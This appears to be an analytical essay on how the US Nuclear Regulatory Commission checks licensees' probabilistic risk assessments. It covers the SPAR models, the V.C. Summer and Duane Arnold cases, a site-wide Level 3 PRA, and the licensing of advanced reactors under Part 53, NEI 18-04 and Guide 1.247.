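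### Fewer experienced reviewers and shorter deadlines

In 2011 the NRC dealt with its shortage of reviewers by taking longer, which it now has less freedom to do. After Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, the NRC shortened its standard review schedules by an average of about 47%. It allowed 12 months to review a second licence renewal for the Hatch plant in Georgia, and 18 months to review an application to build a new plant at Long Mott in Texas. These reviews probably need some of the same specialists as reviews of fire models.

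The agency is also losing staff. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reported in October 2026 that departures were above normal and that the White House's fiscal 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. At a congressional hearing in May, Commissioner Bradley Crowell said the most senior and experienced people were leaving and that interns and fellows would replace them. This is a serious loss for PRA review because new staff cannot learn from a template where to look for undocumented assumptions.

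Part of the time saving may be harmless, because settled methods and standard applications reduce the work. The NRC also says its staff use an AI chat tool to find precedents and compare documents. The tool helps most with requests that resemble earlier ones. A new fire method or an unusual plant layout still needs a specialist's time, and if the deadline is fixed and specialists are scarce, reviewers will probably ask fewer questions rather than decide later.

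In October 2026 the NRC issued a rule that lets reactor developers reuse test data and analysis from Energy and Defense Department programmes. Some commenters feared that the NRC would rely on the other departments' judgement. The NRC replied that the rule delegates none of its review functions and does not let it skip an independent review. The decision therefore stays with the NRC, but reviewers who are free to question a fire model also need the time and experience to do it.

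## Checking licensee numbers with the regulator's own models

NRC staff who doubt a licensee's risk estimate can compare it with their own. The agency keeps a separate risk model for every operating reactor in the country, and staff use these models mainly to rate inspection findings and work out how dangerous real events were.

### The models built in Idaho

Idaho National Laboratory builds and updates the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models under contract to the NRC. They grew out of two sets of simplified event trees from the early 1980s. The NRC's *Status of the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models* describes the programme in 2015, when 75 models covered all 99 operating reactors. The fleet has since shrunk to 94 reactors at 55 plants, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026).

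All SPAR models follow the same naming rules, draw event trees the same way, and start from the same frequencies and failure probabilities, based on industry-wide experience, so an analyst who has learned one model can use any of them. These generic data resemble Category I under the ASME/ANS standard's grades, but analysts can substitute a plant's own figures where they matter. The fault trees are generally less detailed than a licensee's, though the NRC says some SPAR models treat common-cause failure and the loss of outside power in a more sophisticated way.

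All the models cover internal events at power, up to core damage. In 2015 only 22 of the 75 also covered fires and external hazards. Eighteen of those 22 drew on external-event studies from the 1990s, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had judged most of those studies unable to support risk-informed decisions. The staff had added earthquakes to every model by the end of 2017, but some models still lacked fires, internal floods or high winds in 2020 (Hunter, 2021, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2020 Annual Report*). Fire is the most worrying gap, because it can dominate a plant's total risk, as it did in the repair calculation at Clinton.

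The models also lag behind changes at the plants. The staff aimed to give 10 to 12 models a significant update each year, but in fiscal year 2015 they managed six. Updating every model would take seven and a half years at ten a year, and more than twelve at six a year. Analysts made smaller changes to about 30 other models that year because a particular event or finding required them.

### How independent the models are

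The success criteria are probably the most independent part of a SPAR model. NRC staff check some of them with MELCOR, the agency's own computer code for severe accidents, while licensees often rely on the MAAP code, so a weakness in MAAP would not carry over into the staff's results.

Other parts of the NRC's models rely more on the licensee's work. By 2015 the staff had built fire models for four plants that had moved to NFPA 805, including Vogtle in Georgia and V.C. Summer in South Carolina. They built them by condensing the thousands of fire sequences in the licensees' models, so a licensee's mistake about a cable route could carry over into the NRC's model.

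If the licensee volunteers its results, the staff also compare each updated model with the licensee's on the baseline CDF, the chance of core damage after each type of initiating event, and the leading combinations of failures. This catches errors, but it also tends to make the two models more alike. The NRC's work with EPRI on the technical issues behind the main differences tends to have the same effect. For example, all the SPAR models now use a method for support system failures that the NRC and EPRI developed together. When a SPAR model and a licensee's model agree on such a point, the agreement is weaker evidence that they are right than it would be if the models were independent.

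The NRC's status report does not give the results of these comparisons, so an outsider cannot tell how far apart the baseline CDFs are. Lochbaum's ten cases set staff and licensee figures side by side, but they concern plants with something wrong, not normal operation. Some people in the industry regard the SPAR models as too pessimistic. NRC staff told the inspector general's office that a less detailed model does not necessarily give a higher estimate, and that the gaps come largely from what each side assumes about the situation (NRC Office of the Inspector General, *Evaluation of Proposed NRC Modifications to the Probabilistic Risk Assessment Process*, 2017).

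In 2010 NRC staff, with help from industry experts, reviewed one SPAR model of each reactor type against the ASME/ANS standard. The reviewers praised the models' structure and listed improvements, and the staff had finished the most important ones by August 2015. The NRC does not maintain the models under Regulatory Guide 1.200, although it expects this of a licensee that wants to change its licence. The NRC reasons that staff use SPAR to rank events and violations, which demands less of a model than changing a plant's safety requirements does. That is fair for sorting trivial findings from serious ones, but harder to accept when a finding is near a boundary and the licensee's peer-reviewed model gives a lower figure.

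### Rating an inspection finding

When inspectors' screening suggests that a licensee's failure might matter to safety, a risk analyst estimates how much the failure raised the chance of core damage, and the NRC assigns it a colour. Green means very low safety significance, white low to moderate, yellow substantial and red high. For findings about core damage, the boundaries between colours are increases of 1, 10 and 100 in a million. A worse colour leads to more inspection.

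Suppose inspectors at the small plant from the first section learn that a cracked fuel pipe would have stopped one diesel at any time in the past 60 days. With one diesel out, the CDF rises by 91 in a million per year, so 60 days add 15 in a million, and the finding is yellow. Now suppose the diesel would have run for six hours before the crack stopped it, and the grid comes back within six hours in four outages out of five. The crack then matters in only one outage in five, so the increase falls to about 3 in a million and the finding is white.

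Something similar happened at V.C. Summer in November 2022, when one of the plant's emergency diesels leaked fuel during a 24-hour test. The leak began two and a half hours into the run at one drop a minute. It had reached 4,000 drops a minute when staff stopped the engine three and a half hours later, according to a presentation by the plant's owner, Dominion Energy (2023). Vibration had cracked a short length of pipe, and earlier repairs had left the piping misaligned and under stress.

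The plant had found cracks and leaks in this piping at least five times over two decades. In October 2023 the NRC told Dominion in a letter, *Virgil C. Summer Nuclear Station*, that it had provisionally rated the finding yellow. Lochbaum counted only seven yellow findings since 2009, the American Nuclear Society reported.

The dispute was over how long the damaged diesel could have kept running. Dominion arranged to present more information at a conference with the staff in November, and in late December the NRC (2023) announced a final rating of white. AP's *South Carolina Nuclear Plant's Cracked Pipes Get Downgraded Warning From Nuclear Officials* says the rating changed because Dominion showed that the generator could still run for six hours in an emergency. On the usual scale, this means the staff's estimate fell from above 10 in a million to below it.

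Six hours is also how long the engine ran in the test, so the claim had some physical evidence behind it. No fault tree could have supplied that number. The staff started from the SPAR model's estimate, and the licensee then had to produce evidence to change it. Lochbaum's ten cases include none of this kind.

### Near misses as a second check

The NRC also measures how close real events came to core damage, through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Analysts work from the event reports that licensees must send to the agency. If something upset the plant, such as a loss of outside power, they calculate the probability that core damage would have followed. If equipment was broken or missing, they calculate how much that raised the probability of core damage over the time it was out of service, up to a maximum of one year. An event that scores at least 1 in a million is generally a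 precursor, and one that scores at least 1 in 1,000 is a significant precursor.

In 2020 Hunter and his colleagues screened 137 event reports, set aside 108, analysed the other 29 and found seven precursors. The decade from 2011 had 114 precursors, of which 44 were upsets and 70 were equipment faults. Six of the 114 accounted for about 53% of the combined risk.

The worst event of 2020 was at Duane Arnold, a single boiling water reactor in Iowa, and Hunter (2021) reconstructs it in *Final ASP Analysis*. On 10 August a line of thunderstorms crossed the site with winds above 80 miles an hour for more than 20 minutes. The storm damaged all six of the plant's connections to the grid, and the reactor shut down automatically. Both emergency diesel generators were already running because a grid disturbance had started them 14 minutes earlier. That night storm debris clogged a strainer in one generator's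 cooling water supply, and operators opened a bypass. The plant ran on its diesel generators for about 25 hours.

To score the event, the analysts treated everything that had gone wrong as certain: the loss of the grid, the blocked strainer, and a fire pump that was out for maintenance. They gave equipment that had worked, including the diesels, its ordinary chance of failing. They estimated a core damage probability of 8 in 10,000, with a 90% uncertainty range from 1 to 20 in 10,000.

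The analysts first had to alter the SPAR model in more than a dozen ways. The standard version gave operators no credit for bypassing a clogged strainer. It also assumed that the portable pumps and generators bought after Fukushima were as reliable as installed equipment, so Hunter tripled their failure rates. The table shows how some of the remaining uncertainties affect the result.

| Assumption | Core damage probability, per 10,000 |
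|---|---|
| Main estimate | 8 |
| The crew must restore outside power or a diesel within 72 hours | 11 |
| Portable equipment fails ten times as often as installed equipment | 12 |
| The bypassed strainer doubles that diesel's chance of stopping | 15 |
| Crews are five times likelier to make mistakes with portable equipment | 19 |
| No credit for portable equipment | 78 |

Hunter tested nine alternatives in all, and six of them would have made the storm a significant precursor, the first since a set of faults at Davis-Besse in 2002. The main estimate depends heavily on portable equipment that nobody used that day and that was kept in a building the storm slightly damaged. The NRC's model shares this weakness with the licensees' models.

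A separate NRC calculation, made to decide how closely to investigate, put the probability between 2 and 20 in 10,000. One or more staff members formally disagreed with that evaluation, according to slides from the NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho*. Inspectors found no significant violation, so the most dangerous event at an American reactor since 2012 received no colour. The colours measure the licensee's failings, and a plant can come close to an accident without any. NRC staff then looked for other plants with the same exposure, such as single reactors without an additional source of emergency power.

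### What near misses reveal about predicted risk

The storm's score is larger than most plants' estimated CDF added up over eight years. That doesn't show that the estimates are wrong, because a plant's risk can be concentrated in rare events. Nearly all of the small plant's CDF of 9 in a million per year comes from losses of outside power, which happen about once in 25 years and each carry about a 2 in 10,000 chance of core damage. To turn the Duane Arnold score into a frequency, an analyst would need to know how often such a storm strikes. A storm that came once in a century would add 8 in a million per year to the plant's CDF, and one that came once in a thousand years would add less than 1 in a million.

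Near misses are useful for testing how a PRA models the first steps of an accident. The precursors from 2011 to 2020 include 26 losses of outside power in roughly 1,000 reactor-years, or about one per reactor every 40 years, and analysts can compare a PRA's assumed frequency with that rate. Near misses can also reveal links between failures. At Duane Arnold, the storm that cut outside power also sent debris into the diesel generators' cooling water, making the backup power less reliable.

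The record of faulty equipment bears on Lochbaum's complaint that PRAs assume plants contain no design errors. Of the 70 precursors involving faulty equipment, 21 came from design deficiencies. Sixteen had lasted for ten years or more, seven of them since the plant's construction. Until the faults were found, a PRA that gave the equipment its ordinary chance of failing was wrong.

The later steps of an accident, however, have hardly ever happened. Hunter's scores for them come from the SPAR models, so adding up the scores is not an independent test of CDF. The scores of the six largest precursors add up to at least 13 in 10,000. If those six are 53% of the total, the total for the decade is at least 25 in 10,000, or at least 2 to 3 in a million per reactor-year over 1,000 reactor-years. That is compatible with the CDFs that licensees report, but it would be equally compatible if SPAR and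 the licensees' models both understated the chance that a crew fails after the diesels do.

The rate of precursors fell over the decade, and Hunter concludes that the NRC's oversight remains effective and that there is no sign that accumulated risk-informed changes are increasing risk. But the programme's index of total risk showed no statistically significant trend. Because six events account for half the total risk, a moderate rise or fall would be hard to detect. The number of event reports also dropped from 368 in 2016 to 137 in 2020, which could reflect fewer events or less reporting.

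### A full model of one site

SPAR models mostly stop at core damage in one reactor. In 2011 the commissioners told the staff to build a full Level 3 PRA of a whole site, the agency's first new one since a set of studies published in 1990. Work began in 2012 on a site with two nearly identical pressurized water reactors, whose licensee had volunteered. The study covered the reactors, their spent fuel pools and the store of dry fuel casks. The staff were still publishing volumes in September 2025, and all the parts are now public, at least as drafts. The NRC wanted partly to learn how much effort a new Level 3 PRA realistically takes. The fourteen-year timeline is discouraging, although the staff also had to invent methods for combining the risks from several sources.

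Cooper and Kuritzky (2026), in *NRC-RES’ Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, report results for accidents that damage both reactors. They started from the combinations of failures that damage one reactor and estimated how likely the same cause was to affect the other. Where a common-cause failure disabled equipment in the first reactor, they usually assumed a 0.2 chance that it would do the same in the second.

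Suppose the small plant had a twin on the same site and a grid failure always hit both. If everything after that were independent, the frequency of damage to both cores would be 0.04 × 0.000215 × 0.000215, or about 2 in a billion per year. If we instead assume a 0.2 chance that whatever defeated one plant also defeats the other, the frequency would be 0.04 × 0.000215 × 0.2, or about 1.7 in a million per year, nearly a thousand times higher.

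For the real site, Cooper and Kuritzky estimate that one reactor's CDF at power is 125 in a million per year, and that accidents damaging both reactors' cores have a frequency of 13 in a million per year. About a tenth of the accidents that damage one core would therefore damage the other too.

| Cause | Share of accidents that damage both reactors |
|---|---|
| Earthquakes | 53% |
| Loss of the cooling water that serves safety equipment | 25% |
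| Loss of outside power | 14% |
| High winds | 6% |
| Fires | 2% |

For the strongest earthquakes, the analysts assumed that whatever damages one reactor damages its twin, so the two frequencies are the same. They assumed pessimistic links between the reactors in several places and think the total is, if anything, too high. But this site's reactors share few systems, and a site with more shared equipment might do worse. The calculation leaves out shutdown, and its main results describe the plant as it was in 2012, before the portable equipment arrived.

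Even the single-reactor figure is above 100 in a million, the NRC's normal ceiling for licensees that want to add more than a very small risk. The study has no legal bearing on the site, but it suggests that a plant can look riskier once analysts count every hazard.

### Whether a regulator needs models of its own

In 2016 a steering committee of senior NRC managers, worried about the yearly cost of SPAR, had staff examine whether to replace it. The agency could run the licensees' models itself, accept the licensees' results, or keep SPAR. The committee soon dropped the option of accepting the licensees' results, which the industry preferred, because it thought that doing so would compromise the agency's independence.

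The first option turned out to be expensive. Licensees use at least four different software packages, and the staff would have had to learn more than 70 separately built models. The NRC Office of the Inspector General gives two offices' estimates:

| | Keeping SPAR | Using licensees' models |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor regulation office, fiscal year 2019 | $5.4 million | $6.5 to $16.9 million |
| Reactor regulation office, fiscal year 2025 | $4.5 million | $4.9 to $6.6 million |
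| Research office | $3.0 million | $7.9 million to switch, then $3.2 million a year |

On these figures, SPAR costs roughly $40,000 to $70,000 per model each year, and the NRC would save nothing by giving it up. The inspector general's office found that conclusion credible but criticised how the agency had reached it. The regulation office had not finished its analysis or discussed its method with the research office, which runs the SPAR contract. Licensees had been reluctant to share their costs, so the staff had estimated them from public labour statistics. Nobody had written the decision down, even though a Senate committee had asked about it in December 2016. The inspector general's office recommended that the NRC document its position with verifiable costs, and the agency agreed.

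Licensees have reasonable objections to the NRC's SPAR models, which may be years out of date or omit fires. A licensee's own model usually fits its plant better. In January 2017 one licensee asked the NRC to rate findings with the licensee's PRA whenever the two models differed significantly and the licensee's was peer reviewed and more detailed. But under that rule the licensee's figure would prevail exactly when the two sides disagreed, and peer review would become the last check on it. Peer reviewers have missed shared misreadings of the standard, which is a reason to keep another check.

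Owning the models also has benefits even if they are no more accurate than the licensees'. Analysts can study one problem across many plants, as they did after the Duane Arnold storm, without asking dozens of licensees to run calculations. Staff who build and alter models learn where to look for hidden assumptions, which matters more as experienced reviewers leave. Some foreign regulators keep their own models too. The NRC's models are most useful when staff examine the inputs to explain a gap between their figure and the licensee's, as at V.C. Summer. They are least useful for subjects such as portable equipment, where the NRC and licensees rely on the same limited data.

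## Licensing reactors that have no operating history

A reviewer of an operating plant's PRA can walk through the plant, read its failure records and compare its results with those of similar plants. None of this is possible for a new kind of reactor, because its PRA describes a design that exists only on paper. Developers are now working on reactors cooled by molten salt, liquid metal or gas, and on small reactors that use ordinary water in new ways. The NRC has to judge their risk models before anyone has run such a plant commercially.

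The PRA also has a larger role in licensing these reactors. Deterministic rules set the accidents an older plant must withstand long before its licensee used a PRA to request changes. A developer can now use its PRA to help choose the accidents its reactor must withstand and the equipment that must meet the strictest requirements. An error in the PRA could therefore let a plant go into service without a safety system it needs.

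### Modelling a set of drawings

*Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light-Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (Trial Regulatory Guide 1.247, 2022) is the NRC's guide for accepting risk models of reactors not cooled by ordinary water. It covers every stage from early design to operation. Before construction, there is no plant to inspect, so the NRC asks analysts to check the model against design documents, which leave a lot out. Analysts can't trace cables that haven't been laid, so they might not know whether one fire could disable two safety systems. They also can't examine how well a crew follows procedures that don't exist yet.

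The NRC lets applicants add detail to a model as the design develops, but wants the model to cover every technical element from the start. Applicants should also commit to updating it. By the time it loads fuel, a company with a combined licence must have a Level 1 and Level 2 PRA that covers the accident causes and operating states for which the NRC had endorsed standards a year earlier. If the company later applies to renew the licence, the model must cover every accident cause and operating state.

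For new light-water designs, the NRC issued interim staff guidance in 2016 on adapting the 2009 ASME/ANS standard. For other reactors, the NRC endorses the 2021 ASME/ANS standard, with exceptions, in Guide 1.247. The 2021 standard has a much wider scope than most operating plants' models. Analysts must consider every source of radioactive material on the site, including any equipment that reprocesses a molten salt reactor's fuel, and must always model earthquakes.

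CDF and LERF don't suit many of these designs, so the NRC suggests directly estimating the risk of early death for a person living within a mile of the site boundary and the risk of fatal cancer for a person living within 10 miles. Applicants can define other measures if they justify them.

The NRC also wants analysts to survey possible hazards before they consult existing lists, because people who start from a list tend not to look beyond it and may overlook an unfamiliar accident. This is sensible advice, but the analysts' ideas about what can go wrong will still come mostly from light-water reactors.

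### Peer review without a comparison plant

NEI 20-09, the industry's peer review guide for these reactors, keeps most of the process used at operating plants. Reviewers should know the reactor type and have experience with PRAs at the same stage of a plant's life. They compare the results with those of similar plants "if available", but such results usually aren't available for a first design. The NRC expects that a team reviewing a plant before operation won't know every aspect of the design, and it agrees with NEI that the developer's specialists should support the review.

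That arrangement is hard to avoid, but it makes the reviewers more dependent on the people whose work they are judging. Reviewers at an operating plant can inspect the equipment themselves, while those reviewing a design learn how a novel cooling system behaves largely from the engineers who invented it.

The rules on new methods are tighter. Under NEI 20-09, a developer cannot use a newly developed method in a PRA that supports a licence application while the method has an open peer review finding. The developer can instead submit the method to the NRC, and the staff may want to examine a fundamentally novel method themselves. If the developer skips peer review and cannot otherwise give the staff confidence in the model, the NRC plans to review the model in depth.

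The NRC began a two-year trial of Guide 1.247 in May 2022, hoping to learn from applications. In early 2024 the staff decided to extend the trial, partly to gain experience with peer reviews, according to the NRC web page *Endorsement of ASME/ANS RA-S-1.4 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Standard*. That November, the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Follow Up on Comments Regarding Trial Use Regulatory Guide 1.247* (2024) recorded the agency's plan to finalise the guide in 2025 and 2026. Instead, the staff reissued it for trial in August 2026. The NRC's notice, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026), attributes the new trial to technical issues that the staff can best resolve by testing the guide on real applications. Comments close on 19 October, and a three-year trial follows. The staff will then draft a final version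 and invite comments again, so the final guide is unlikely to appear before 2030. Until then, the staff can withdraw any position in the guide.

### Fifty tests without a failure

Under Guide 1.247, analysts should combine general industry data with evidence specific to the technology and design, account for the conditions the equipment will face, and state the uncertainty. This is hard to do when there is little evidence.

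Suppose a new reactor removes heat after shutdown by letting air flow past the vessel. Two dampers can admit the air, and either is enough. The developer has opened a prototype damper 50 times without a failure. The observed failure rate is zero, but an analyst would not use zero in a PRA, because a damper that failed 6% of the time would still pass 50 tests in a row about one time in 20.

When equipment has had no failures in 50 tests, analysts often estimate its failure probability using a starting assumption called the Jeffreys prior, which acts like an earlier record of half a failure in one test. The estimate is then 0.5 / 51, or about 0.01. The range with a 90% chance of containing the true value runs from 0.00004 to 0.04, a nearly thousandfold difference.

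Suppose the plant loses its normal cooling once every ten years, and 4% of damper failures disable both dampers, as with the diesels at the small plant. The table shows how often both dampers would fail when needed. The ranges reflect only the uncertainty about a single damper.

| Evidence | Average chance that a damper fails | Accidents per million years | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tests, no failures | 0.01 | 65 | 0.2 to 280 |
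| The same tests, plus borrowed data worth 1 failure in 500 | 0.002 | 8 | 0.4 to 24 |
| 1,000 tests, no failures | 0.0005 | 2 | 0.008 to 8 |

The borrowed data might come from dampers in ordinary power stations. Adding it cuts the estimate by a factor of eight without any new tests of the reactor's own damper. If the borrowed dampers worked in clean, cool air and the new ones will sit next to a hot reactor vessel, the lower estimate may be wrong. It would be more useful for a reviewer to ask why the borrowed data applies than to check the arithmetic.

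Fifty tests of one damper, or even many more, also do not measure how often two fail together, so for a first design the estimate of shared failures is probably the weakest number in the model. The 4% is a guess based on other equipment, and at 10% the average in the first row would rise from 65 to about 120 in a million.

### Letting the model choose the accidents

NEI 18-04 is the industry's method for using a PRA in designing reactors not cooled by ordinary water. The Licensing Modernization Project developed it to cover the choice of accident cases, the classification of equipment and defence in depth, and the NRC endorsed it in 2020. Developers group similar accident sequences from the PRA into families, sort the families by frequency, and compare each family's radiation dose at the site boundary with a target.

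| Family | Frequency per plant per year | Dose target |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated operational occurrence | At least 1 in 100 | 0.1 rem for an event expected every year, rising to 1 rem |
| Design basis event | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 rem at the frequent end, 25 rem at the rare end |
| Beyond design basis event | 1 in 2 million to 1 in 10,000 | 25 rem at the frequent end, 750 rem at the rare end |

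A radiation dose of 25 rem is roughly 80 times what an average American receives from natural sources in a year. The targets guide the design, and meeting them does not by itself make a plant acceptable. Developers also compare the plant's total risk with limits based on the NRC's safety goals.

The developer has to pick a set of equipment that can keep the design basis events within the targets. This equipment is classed as safety-related and must meet the strictest requirements. The developer then analyses each event again, with pessimistic assumptions and only this equipment working, to show that the dose stays below 25 rem. Other equipment gets special treatment if it matters to risk or to defence in depth.

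Whether a design meets its target can depend on which frequency estimate is used. Suppose the damper accident would give a dose of 20 rem at the site boundary. At the average estimate of 65 in a million, it is a beyond design basis event, and 20 rem is within the target. At the top of the range, 280 in a million, it is a design basis event with a target of about 12 rem, and the design fails. At the bottom, it is too rare to appear in the table. Under NEI 18-04, developers have to look at the range as well as the average and test an accident that straddles a boundary against both sets of targets. This protects against a slightly wrong estimate, but not against an accident that is missing from the PRA.

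NRC staff acknowledged in a draft white paper that the method gives PRA results a larger role in the safety case, which puts an "additional burden" on applicants to show that those results are acceptable (NRC). That principle is right but difficult to apply, because the applications that depend most on the model have the least evidence for checking it.

### An accident that started with a rescue

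In January 2023 the NRC certified the design of NuScale's small light-water reactor, which had no operating history. NuScale estimated a core damage frequency from internal events of less than 1 in a billion per year. If the core loses water, valves open and let steam into a steel containment vessel, where it condenses, and the water flows back to the core without pumps.

The reactor's water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and helps keep the reactor shut down. Boron mostly stays behind when water boils, so the water that condenses from the steam contains little of it. In 2020 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned that operators trying to refill the reactor after an accident could push this low-boron water into the core and restart the chain reaction. The committee supported certification but wanted this possibility resolved before anyone built a plant.

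This was an error of commission, a type of mistake that the commissioners had called a weak spot of PRAs in 1995. When a CDF is below 1 in a billion, almost any accident that the analysts left out could be more likely than all the accidents they included combined. The problem came from the chemistry of the design and a well-meant action by the crew, so more valve tests would not have exposed it, and the committee's question was more useful than a more precise CDF.

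### Part 53 and its alternatives to a PRA

In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write a licensing framework that did not assume a light-water reactor. The resulting rule, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), known as Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026. Developers can still use the older licensing rules instead.

For design basis accidents, Part 53 keeps a fixed limit of 25 rem in two hours for a person at the edge of the plant's exclusion area. For other accidents, the applicant must show an appropriate level of safety using a comprehensive risk metric, a measure of the plant's overall risk that the NRC finds acceptable. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes NEI 18-04 as central to this approach and reports that the NRC has already approved some applications that use it.

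Risk analysis also affects more decisions than it did under the older rules. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes PRA as central to equipment classification, emergency planning and security planning. The applicant proposes the risk metrics and the objectives the plant should meet. The NRC does not treat these objectives as limits that a licensee must continuously show it is meeting.

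The draft rule relied more heavily on PRA than the final rule does. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that promotes advanced reactors, asked the NRC in its comments to also accept other qualitative or quantitative methods. The final rule allows a PRA, another systematic risk evaluation, or a combination. Supporters say this flexibility helps developers whose technology lacks the data for a full PRA.

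The case for letting developers replace a risk calculation with a qualitative evaluation is strongest for very small reactors. If a developer can show that even the worst release would harm nobody outside the site, modeling thousands of accident sequences adds little. The case is weaker for larger plants, because a qualitative evaluation doesn't supply the missing failure data. Engineers still have to judge whether the dampers will open, but without a calculation nobody sees that their evidence leaves a thousandfold range in the probability of failure.

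### Whether "safe enough" has a definition

The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, objects in *Part 53* that the rule does not define a single, transparent standard of acceptable safety. The NRC refers to the numerical health objectives that follow from its safety goals, but the rule does not make them binding. The institute expects most applicants to choose them anyway to avoid an argument with the staff. It argues that applicants must now define a standard as well as meet it, and that what the rule requires in practice will depend on guidance, staff interpretation and the first few decisions.

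Developers dislike this because they cannot predict the outcome. Reviewers also cannot easily compare two plants if one applicant uses a PRA and cancer risk and the other uses a qualitative method and its own measure. The NRC had the same trouble with the plant studies of the 1990s, when licensees chose their own methods and definitions.

The criticism has limits, since the 25 rem limit is definite and the health objectives are a familiar benchmark. The NRC has also begun to fill the gap. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, a draft guide it issued in August 2026, describes methods its staff would accept for developing the metrics and objectives. Comments closed on 21 September. The guide will be voluntary, but any number in it would probably become the standard that applicants use.

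The Breakthrough Institute also objects to Part 53's requirement for defence in depth. An applicant cannot rely on a single engineered feature, human action or procedure to deal with accidents beyond the design basis, although it can take credit for the natural behaviour of the reactor. The institute considers the requirement a leftover from older designs that may add equipment without reducing risk much. That might be true for a mature technology, but if a reactor's key components have passed only 50 tests, a second barrier of a different kind protects against errors that the PRA cannot measure, including a wrong guess about shared failures.

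Part 53 also lets a manufacturer load fuel into a reactor at the factory and ship it to the site, if the reactor has features to prevent a chain reaction on the way. Guide 1.247 does not cover the risk during factory construction or transport, so an applicant would have to work out with the staff how to assess it.

### Changing a plant after it has a licence

The criteria for deciding whether a plant can be changed without NRC approval are based on a mainly deterministic safety case, so they may not fit a plant licensed under NEI 18-04, whose accident cases come largely from its PRA. In June 2026 the NRC therefore issued Regulatory Guide 1.261, which it announced in *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation* (2026). The guide endorses, with clarifications, an industry method for evaluating changes at these plants. Each licensee still has to request an exemption from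 the existing rule and propose matching licence conditions.

Weaknesses in the original PRA carry over into the change process. If the model omits an accident, the developer may leave out equipment that would stop it. Years later, the licensee could use the same model to argue that removing another protection adds almost no risk. Failure records collected in the meantime would correct some of the model's inputs but would not add the missing accident.

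The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, would let other licensees use risk numbers similarly. POWER counts 17 measures in the rule, and the NRC estimates that it would save the agency and the industry a net $1.86 billion. Under the proposed guidance, a licensee could show that a change does not significantly increase accidents if the change adds less than 0.5 in a million to CDF and less than 0.05 in a million to LERF per year. The plant's total CDF and LERF would also have to stay below the usual ceilings of 100 and 10 in a million per year.

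These limits are tight, so a change at the small plant that raised the steam pump's failure probability from 0.05 to 0.053 would exceed the CDF limit. But the result depends on the model's accuracy, and no NRC reviewer would see the calculation beforehand. The staff would consider other measures for reactors where CDF and LERF do not apply.

### Thresholds for credible accidents

A draft guide accompanying the proposed rule would set frequency thresholds for initiating events. Developers would use traditional pessimistic methods to analyse any event expected at least once in 10,000 reactor-years. They could use realistic assumptions for events expected between once in 10,000 and once in a million reactor-years, and could generally leave out anything rarer. To allow for uncertainty, they would compare the upper 95% confidence bound of each event's estimated frequency with the thresholds.

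That safeguard is hard for a new design to meet. If an event has never happened, the upper bound on its frequency is about 3 divided by the years of operating experience. Experience alone would put the event below the threshold of 1 in 10,000 per year only after about 30,000 reactor-years without an occurrence, and would rule it out as incredible only after about 3 million. A first-of-a-kind reactor has no operating record, so developers will have to rely on engineering models of how pipes crack or vessels leak, and reviewers will have to judge those models.

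The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards called the approach viable and supported the rule as a whole in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter to the NRC's chairman. It noted that the draft applies its thresholds to initiating events, whereas NEI 18-04 classifies complete accident sequences and uses different cut-offs. The two also define "design basis event" differently. The committee suggested adding limits on the consequences of accidents in each band, as NEI 18-04 does.

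The committee objected more firmly to the draft guide's statement that compliance with the older licensing rules inherently provides adequate defence in depth. The statement is true of large light-water reactors, for which the NRC wrote the rules. Requirements such as the one on station blackout came from experience with those plants. A reactor with an unfamiliar coolant and passive safety systems may have other weak points, and the committee wanted the staff to say when a separate assessment is necessary.

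The committee found a similar gap in a draft siting guide, which would classify reactors by the radiation dose they could cause if nothing limited an accident. Under the draft, analysts are to assume widespread equipment failure, but it is unclear whether they must also consider a sudden surge in power during which the reactor fails to shut down. In some very small reactors, this could be much worse than a loss of cooling.

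### Test data from other federal programmes

New designs will build up an operating record fastest if developers can test them, and several developers are doing so under the Energy and Defense Departments. According to K&L Gates, the rule the NRC proposed in April for using this work would require an applicant to identify how the earlier authorisation satisfies NRC regulations and to address any changes in the design, site, hazards or safety assumptions. FedScoop reported in October that the NRC had finalised the rule.

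For a PRA, the test results matter more than the other department's approval. A year of running a small prototype could show whether the dampers jam in real heat and whether analysts had the basic physics right. It would provide little evidence about events expected once in 10,000 years or about a larger reactor with different equipment.

The Breakthrough Institute points out that this policy may make an authorisation from another department easier to cite than one from the NRC. An applicant under Part 53 cannot directly reference approvals that the NRC granted under its older licensing rules, although it can reuse the technical information behind them.

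### The fear of weaker review

Several of these changes have raised concerns that the NRC will review new reactors less thoroughly. Licensees would approve more of their own changes. Under the July proposal, they could also change some calculation methods without NRC approval if the agency had approved their procedure for checking such methods. The Advisory Committee thought established vendors could manage this because they have test data and operating experience, but that developers of advanced reactors would find it difficult.

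The committee was most specific about changes that licensees approve themselves. The draft guidance gives detailed numerical limits but little advice on judging whether a change preserves safety margins and defence in depth. NRC staff now check those judgements when they review licence amendments. The committee recommended that inspectors focus on these judgements in early audits and that the NRC revise its guidance if problems appear. It was less worried about the quality of the PRAs, citing decades of peer reviews at operating plants, but those reviews do not cover reactor types that have never had an operating plant.

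The chairman, Ho Nieh, says the aim is to remove rigid rules and unnecessary conservatism, and that applicants will have a choice of licensing routes. The proposal keeps the requirements for defence in depth and sufficient safety margins. But the committee warned that the proposal's breadth and speed could produce contradictions, and asked the staff to look for them during the comment period. The agency will have to do this with fewer experienced reviewers and shorter deadlines than before.

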